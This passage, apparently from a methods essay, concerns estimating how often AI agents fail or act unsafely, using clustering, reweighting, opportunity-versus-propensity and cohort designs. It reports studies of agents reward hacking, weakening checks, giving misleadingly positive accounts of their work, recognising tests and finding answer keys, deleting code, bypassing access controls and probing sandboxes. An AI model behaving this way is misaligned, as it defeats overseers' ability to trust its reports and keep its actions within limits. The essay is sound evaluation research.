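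Resampling can't make up for a shortage of affected tasks, though. With only two affected tasks, about 14% of the new samples contain neither, and the interval runs from 0% to 1.0%. It includes zero even though severe actions happened, and its upper end is too low. If the log contained no severe runs, every new sample would give exactly 0%. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate. This model avoids impossible values, but with so few affected tasks, the result will depend noticeably on its starting assumptions.

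Tasks can also resemble each other. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks in about 80 families to measure a model's time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. It computes intervals by resampling families, then tasks within them, then attempts. These intervals can be very wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

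### Eight attempts at 150 tasks

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (October 2026) shows how strongly a task can determine the result. Its main agent, built on the model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 software tasks eight times each. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Another 24 tasks had exactly one success or exactly one failure. The researchers took the failed runs they studied from the remaining 21.

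They chose those 21 tasks because no step can lower the agent's chance of success much on a task it almost never solves, and failures are rare accidents on a task it nearly always solves.

The spread of successes implies an r of about 0.75 and a design effect of 6.3. The agent's 1,200 runs therefore give about as much information as 190 independent runs, and the margin of error on its 31.7% failure rate is 6.6 percentage points instead of 2.6. Outcomes varied more between attempts in *AgentLens* (2026), where a mid-range model attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. Half of those scenarios had both successes and failures, compared with 30% of the tasks here.

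### Counting failures per step

To find where failed runs went wrong, the researchers restarted the agent many times from points along 47 of them. The share of restarts that succeeded showed the remaining chance of success at each point, and the decisive step was the one where that chance fell most. The researchers also asked four language-model judges to mark the first mistake in each of these runs and in ten successful ones.

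Two of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave nearly identical answers, but no other pair agreed on more than 21 of the 57 runs. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately from the same pages, agreed on 15 of 30 failed runs. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers on the 47 failed runs named the decisive step.

That last figure probably makes the judges look worse than they are. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step clearly caused the failure. The replay method is also imprecise, finding the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured curves.

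The disagreement between judges is still a serious problem for any rate of mistakes per step. GPT-6.1 Sol marked a mistake in 54 of the 57 runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 37. If both counts were divided by the same number of steps, Sol's rate would be 46% higher than o3's. Sol also placed its marks earlier, typically about a quarter of the way through a run, compared with about halfway for o3. A claim about how soon agents go wrong could therefore depend on which model judges the runs. Unsafe actions should be easier to count per step because a command that deletes a folder, for example, appears at a definite step in the log.

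Steps from the same task are not independent either. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 partial solutions to 500 reasoning questions and estimates a design effect of 30.8, so the partial solutions are equivalent to about 800 independent observations. In the replay study, the judges placed 81% of their 162 labels after the decisive drop or on a step where the chance of success did not fall. Treating the labels as independent gives an interval of 75% to 87%, while resampling by task gives 70% to 92%.

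### Runs, tasks and agents

The replay study also ran a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks. The results give several correct failure rates:

| Unit | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 380 of 1,200 (31.7%) | 792 of 1,200 (66.0%) |
| Tasks failed at least once | 73 of 150 (48.7%) | 136 of 150 (90.7%) |
| Tasks failed every time | 28 of 150 (18.7%) | 65 of 150 (43.3%) |

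Counted per agent, the rate is 100%, because both agents failed at least once.

The failure rate per run is the easiest to compare across studies, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The share of tasks failed at least once rises with every extra attempt. For the stronger agent, it would have been about 32% with one attempt, 37% with two and 42% with four. Developers need the rate per run if their users will try something only once, but to know how many kinds of task could ever go wrong, they need the share of tasks failed at least once and the number of attempts per task.

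As with the office tasks of Li and colleagues, readers can't always convert between the share of tasks with at least one failure and the share of attempts that failed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts, but did not report how many of the sampled responses were harmful.

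How certain a claim about agents in general can be depends on how many agents were tested, however many runs each contributes. The 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected come from only three models in two scaffolds, and Devstral-2's success rate was 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. In a sample from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, two agents accounted for 10 of the 18 cases in which an agent acted on invalid evidence. The estimated rate was 47%, but it ranged from 40% to 51% when agents were left out one at a time. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, the usual corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters, and few studies test that many models.

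### How mining changes the weights

Even if every case in a mined set is genuine, the set may give some tasks far more weight than others. The replay study took at most three failed runs from any task, so a task with six failures counted no more than one with three. The study's 21 tasks accounted for only 84 of the stronger agent's 380 failures, while the 28 tasks that agent never solved accounted for 224. The selection was sensible for studying where success is lost, but the selected runs don't represent the agent's failures as a whole.

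Other searches give a few tasks extra weight. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that staff first checked o3's suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench. They then read every run in the three task families where they had found cheating, and found many more examples, including failed attempts to cheat. On one task, o3 cheated in every run. Failed attempts in other families would have been much easier to miss.

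Suppose one broken task in the invented corpus produced 20 of the 200 unsafe runs, all severe. The other 180 unsafe runs came from 100 tasks and included 20 severe runs, spread evenly among those tasks.

| Unsafe runs collected | Cases | Share from the broken task | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 10% | 20% |
| One per task | 101 | 1% | 12% |
| All from the broken task, a quarter of the rest | 65 | 31% | 38% |

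The 20% applies to unsafe runs, the 12% to a typical task on which the agent did something unsafe, and the 38% only to the data the researcher collected.

If the researcher left cases out at random, they can recover the 20% from either of the smaller sets by weighting each remaining case by the inverse of its probability of being kept. This requires a record of how many cases each task produced or what share the researcher kept. Reporting the rate with and without the broken task also helps. The unsafe-action rate is 2.0% with the task and 1.8% without it, so the task affects severity much more than frequency.

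## From a benchmark rate to a rate in real use

Even an accurate benchmark failure rate can be wrong for real use, because users give the agent different tasks. If only the mix of tasks differs, researchers can correct the rate with simple arithmetic. The correction is harder if the agent also behaves differently outside a test or has fewer chances to do harm in real work.

### Standardisation

An overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type of task:

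overall rate = sum over types of (share of runs of that type × failure rate for that type)

Epidemiologists face the same issue when they compare death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher overall death rate than a younger country even if its death rate is lower at every age. To compare countries fairly, epidemiologists apply each country's death rates by age to the same age distribution, a method called standardisation. For agents, task type can take the place of age.

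LiveClawBench, one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, sorts its tasks into three tiers of difficulty. Its 17 models failed 31.3% of runs in the easiest tier, 71.0% in the middle one and 96.2% in the hardest. The overall rate depends heavily on how common each tier is:

| Mix of tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own mix | 58.2% |
| One third from each tier | 66.2% |
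| 80% easiest, 15% middle, 5% hardest | 40.5% |

The failure rate in real use can therefore rise even as agents improve. Suppose a new model fails a tenth less often in every tier, and users respond by giving it harder work, shifting the mix from 80/15/5 to 60/25/15. The overall failure rate rises from 40.5% to 45.9%.

These figures pool strong and weak models, so someone who relies on a single model should use that model's own rates by tier. But the task seems to matter more than the model in this collection. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826 using only a task's tier and subject area, and 0.568 using only the model's identity.

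The same calculation works for unsafe actions. In the invented corpus, 6% of runs on hard tasks and 1% of runs on easy tasks are unsafe. A fifth of the tasks are hard, so the overall rate is 2%. The rate would be 1.25% at a company where 5% of tasks are hard and 5.5% at one where 90% are.

Reweighting can also make an estimate less precise. If tasks within each group are alike, the corpus's 2% failure rate has a margin of error of 0.27 percentage points, and the reweighted 5.5% has a margin of 0.94 points. The second margin is larger because the reweighted estimate depends mostly on the 2,000 runs on hard tasks.

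Standardisation can't estimate the failure rate on types of task that the benchmark lacks. Suppose a tenth of a company's requests are of a type that LiveClawBench doesn't include, and the rest follow the 80/15/5 mix. The overall failure rate could be from about 36% to 46%, depending on how often the agent fails on that tenth.

### Whether the rates carry over

The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each type of task is the same in real use as on the benchmark. This may not hold, because real requests are often vaguer than benchmark tasks, and a user may notice a mistake and step in. Also, if a benchmark retires its easiest tasks, its "easy" tier will be harder than most easy work.

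Unsafe actions pose a further problem because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose an agent never acts unsafely when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in half of its benchmark runs. A measured rate of 2% would then mean a rate of 4% in the runs where it suspected nothing. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, the same measured rate would mean a rate of 20% in the others. Reweighting the tasks would not reveal this higher rate.

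The bias can also go the other way. In March 2026, Anthropic published a report on "eval awareness" in Claude Opus 4.6 on the BrowseComp benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites the report as a case of a model locating an encrypted set of answers. An agent can do this only when an answer key exists, so a cheating rate that includes such runs may overstate how often agents cheat at ordinary work.

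Anthropic's report and the few cases that Lim and Neo found show that agents sometimes recognize tests, but not how much this changes a typical failure rate. Comparing runs that mention a test with the other runs wouldn't isolate this effect, because artificial-looking tasks probably prompt more suspicion and may also differ in how much harm they make possible.

### Opportunity and propensity

An agent can't delete a database that it has no access to, or skip a code review that nobody asked for. The rate of an unsafe action is therefore the product of two probabilities:

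rate = chance of an opportunity × chance that the agent takes it

The second probability is often called the agent's propensity. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 runs in the invented corpus contain an opportunity for an unsafe action, and the agent takes it in 200 of them. The opportunity rate is 5%, the propensity is 40%, and their product is the usual 2%. The same agent would act unsafely in 40% of runs on a benchmark that built an opportunity into every task, but in 0.4% of runs at a company where only 1% of runs offered one.

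The same 2% could also come from opportunities in half of all runs and a propensity of 4%. With opportunities this common, a developer would probably have to change the agent's behaviour. If opportunities are rare and the agent usually takes them, removing a few permissions may prevent most of the harm.

To separate the two, researchers need to identify opportunities without looking at what the agent did. If they recognised an opportunity only when an agent took it, every propensity would be 100%. Benchmark designers can avoid this by creating the opportunities themselves.

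### Benchmarks that supply the opportunity

Prasad and colleagues gave agents small machine-learning problems and asked them to improve their score on a public test. Each problem contained a shortcut that raised the public score without making the solution work on new data. In one type of problem, the agent could look up answers from near-identical training examples. They ran seven agents 180 times each, and two language-model judges decided whether each submitted solution depended on the shortcut. The judges called the solution reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts.

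That figure is an average over three equally common types of problem, with rates of 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%. Without the last type, where the data contained nothing to learn, it would be 77.5%. The figure also falls as the dataset grows, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available. That claim seems too strong, given how much the rate varies among only three types of problem.

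Their preliminary experiments show how much the opportunity to cheat matters. They ran several agents through an existing research pipeline without planting shortcuts, and saw no cheating. They then told the agents that funding depended on the results and set impossible targets, and still saw no clear cheating. These experiments were small, and the pipeline also gave agents stricter instructions. Even so, quoting 57.1% as the rate of cheating in automated research would ignore how the tasks were built.

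Another benchmark puts a hazard in every task. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks in simulated software projects. Some tasks have malicious instructions in the project's files. Others involve a reasonable request that can be carried out in a risky way, or a request that a warning in the files shows to be unsafe. Averaged over the models, 64.6% of runs were harmful, meaning the agent took or recommended an unsafe action.

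Hu and colleagues mainly report a rate that excludes runs where the agent couldn't do the task or refused it unnecessarily. This keeps a model from looking safe just because it gets nothing done, and it raises the average to 73.7%. The rate over all attempts is also correct, but the rate with these exclusions is closer to a propensity.

The difference matters when comparing models, because a more capable agent more often gets far enough to do harm. DeepSeek-V3 was harmful in about 54% of all its runs and its successor V3.2 in about 69%, while the share of runs that counted as incapable fell from 26.1% to 13.8%. If V3.2 had been no more likely than V3 to do harm when it was capable, about 62% of its runs would still have been harmful.

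The scaffold has a similar effect. On a sample of 100 tasks, replacing the benchmark's own scaffold with either of two others reduced the harmful share of all runs from about 63% to about 53%. The share of runs that ended safely was about 26% with each of the three scaffolds, so the harmful share fell because agents were incapable about twice as often, not because they were much safer.

Neither benchmark can show how often opportunities arise in real use, because its designers put one in every task. A developer who can count opportunities some other way can still use the results. If 1% of a company's coding tasks had a hazard like those in *SABER*, and agents responded to it in the same way, about 0.6% of the company's runs would be harmful.

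### Two behaviours in 8,600 real coding sessions

Records of real use contain whatever opportunities for failure users happened to create. In August 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of about 8,600 such records. It covers two behaviours: giving the user a misleadingly positive account of the work, and weakening a check on the work without permission.

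The sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the lab's own use of coding agents. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric for each behaviour. While developing the rubrics, the researchers checked verdicts on 100 random sessions and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict. A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

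| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading account of the work, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Misleading account of the work, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakened check, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Weakened check, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Transluce's introduction to its study of 8,600 sessions gives the rate of severe cases as around 2% for each behaviour. That rate applies only to the public sessions, which are one of the study's two sources and make up a little over half of the total. Across both sources, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour. The combined rate isn't a better estimate of the rate in real use, because it depends on how many sessions the researchers had from each source. The difference between the two sources suggests that real use doesn't have a single rate.

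Differences in opportunity probably explain some of the gap. Transluce points out that many coding sessions involve no monitoring or review, so the agent has no check to weaken. One user, whose sessions had explicit rules about code review, accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of weakened checks. The remaining cases are about 1.1% of the public sessions.

The results also put rough limits on the agents' propensity. Under the rubric, the judge can flag a session for weakening a check only if it finds a check that applied to the agent's work. If the judge was right about the 14.7% of public sessions it flagged, at least that many had such a check. Severe cases therefore occurred in between 1.9% and 13% of the sessions where they were possible. Counting the sessions that had a check would replace this range with a single estimate.

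Because severe cases are rare, errors by the judge could matter too. Transluce doesn't report a false-positive rate, but the judge flagged at most one severe case of a weakened check among 3,671 of the lab's own sessions. False alarms must therefore be very rare in sessions like those. They may be more common in the public sessions, which contain many more borderline cases. The judge may also have missed severe cases, since the researchers found omissions hard to detect and told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence.

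Transluce warns readers not to compare models using this data, because each model has a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that people choose for difficult projects may look worse than one they use for small edits. Claude Opus 4.6 also accounts for nearly four-fifths of the public sessions, while some models have fewer than 50, so the overall rates mostly describe that one model and the people who used it.

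Real sessions largely avoid the problem of test recognition, because the agent is doing real work for a real user and any suspicion of a test is part of how it behaves in use. However, researchers can't inspect everything they would like to. Transluce often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code, and some users seemed content for the agent to skip a step.

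The 2% rate in these sessions doesn't contradict the benchmark rates of 57.1% and 64.6%. But dividing one rate by another wouldn't reliably show how common opportunities are, because the three studies measure different behaviours.

### Failures reported on GitHub

The complaints that users post when an agent goes wrong are also evidence about real use. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these down to 789 candidates, and people confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use.

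Such a collection is good for learning what can go wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the failures into kinds and compared them with 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. Destructive operations, such as deleting working code, appeared in 134 of the reports, and agents got around access controls in 100. Neither kind of failure appeared in any of the papers. A benchmark designer could use these results to decide which opportunities for failure to build into new tasks.

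The reports also describe kinds of failure that a short benchmark run would miss. In one, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an expensive database without checking the size of the data or the price, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. A grader that checked only whether the database worked would have passed the run.

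The collection can't show how often any of this happens. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3%, but that is the share of collected issues that describe a safety failure. A rate per use needs the number of uses, and also the chance that a user who experiences a failure will report it:

rate of failure = reported failures ÷ (number of uses × chance that a failure is reported)

The reports are equally consistent with failure rates of about 0.5% and about 0.0005%. The rate would be about 0.5% if users had run these tools 10 million times and reported one of every 100 failures, and about 0.0005% if they had run them a billion times and reported one of every ten.

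Comparisons within the collection also need a denominator. Al Hasan and Biswas found that more than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing and setup or configuration. This may mean that those tasks are risky, or only that people often use agents for them. If they made up 65% of all use, their failure rate would be the same as for other tasks. If they made up 40%, it would be about 2.8 times as high, assuming users are equally likely to report failures in either group. A random sample of ordinary sessions could serve as controls, which would avoid having to count every use.

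Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical severity. As with mined failures, this percentage is probably well above the one for all failures, since users are more likely to report severe ones.

### Following a cohort of agents

Epidemiologists often deal with missing denominators by running a cohort study, in which they choose a group of people first and then record what happens to them. Well-known cohort studies linked smoking to heart disease and cancer. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) tried the same design on AI agents. They enrolled 200 agents built on nine models and gave each one the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order.

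The study examined whether curiosity leads to probing. An agent counted as curious if it opened a file in its task folder that the task didn't require. It counted as probing if it went beyond the assignment, for example by looking outside the folder or trying something the environment blocked. The instructions identified the required files but didn't tell the agent to open or avoid the others.

Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks (18%), but only 72 of the 200 agents (36%) ever did so, averaging nearly nine tasks each. If every agent had an independent 18% chance of probing on each task, about 97% of them would have probed at least once in 18 tasks. Probing was very unevenly spread, probably because some models probe much more than others.

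The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when an agent had been curious earlier in the same task as when it had not (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). This comparison adjusts for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity does cause probing, Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing, with an interval from 5% to 38%.

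The cause could easily be something else. An agent that gets stuck may open spare files and then search the rest of the computer, even if opening the files didn't lead to the search. The study didn't adjust for whether the agent was stuck. Since the interval almost reaches 1, a modest bias of this kind could account for much of the association. The trend over time is also little evidence of a strong effect. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the other twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19%.

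The cohort has a proper denominator, and the researchers sampled model developers roughly in proportion to their estimated share of real use, which is a step towards standardising by model. But every task was data analysis in a sandbox, and every task folder gave the agent an opportunity for curiosity. Jiang and Colditz write that their findings show "what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave".

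### Rerunning agents instead of observing them

Researchers can experiment on agents, whereas epidemiologists have to observe smokers because they can't make people smoke for 20 years. Researchers can run the same agent on the same task many times and choose at random which runs are assigned a particular condition. Random assignment balances the influence of hidden causes, such as the agent being stuck, which statistical adjustment can't do if nobody has measured them.

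In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues ran half of their tasks with an added instruction that warned against invalid shortcuts. Reward hacking fell by 6.2 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 9.5. Because the researchers controlled the instruction, they didn't need to ask whether more careful agents had been more likely to receive it. The effect differed greatly between models. The rate fell by 24 points for GPT-5.4 but rose by 8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

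Jiang and Colditz anticipate the objection, arguing that an agent instructed to be curious demonstrates obedience and may behave differently from one that becomes curious unprompted. This is a good reason not to assign the behaviour by instruction, but researchers can assign the circumstances instead. In half of the runs, they could leave out the spare files or block the agent from opening them. Blocking access is close to the preventive measure Jiang and Colditz suggest, and a randomised test would show directly whether it reduces probing.

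Researchers could even study the effect of an agent's past this way. The agents in the cohort carried notes from one task to the next in a notebook. In a second cohort of 106 agents, those that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next answer wrong (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation of checking). Unlike a nurse's medical history, a notebook can be copied and edited, so a researcher could give many agents the same notebook, edit half of the copies, and compare the next answers.

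The objection seems right for questions about causes in a sandbox, where a cohort is mainly useful for suggesting which experiments to run. The objection is much weaker for questions about frequency. An experiment can show that spare files increase probing, but only observation of real use can show how many users have spare files in their folders or how often agents open them.

Real sessions are also difficult to rerun faithfully. The user's replies depended on what the agent did the first time, and the company's database may have changed since. Researchers would have to simulate both, which could bring back the problem of agents recognizing that they are being tested. If a developer can't rebuild the setting, the best available design may be to follow a defined group of agents through their ordinary work, provided the developer records every session and not only those that went wrong.
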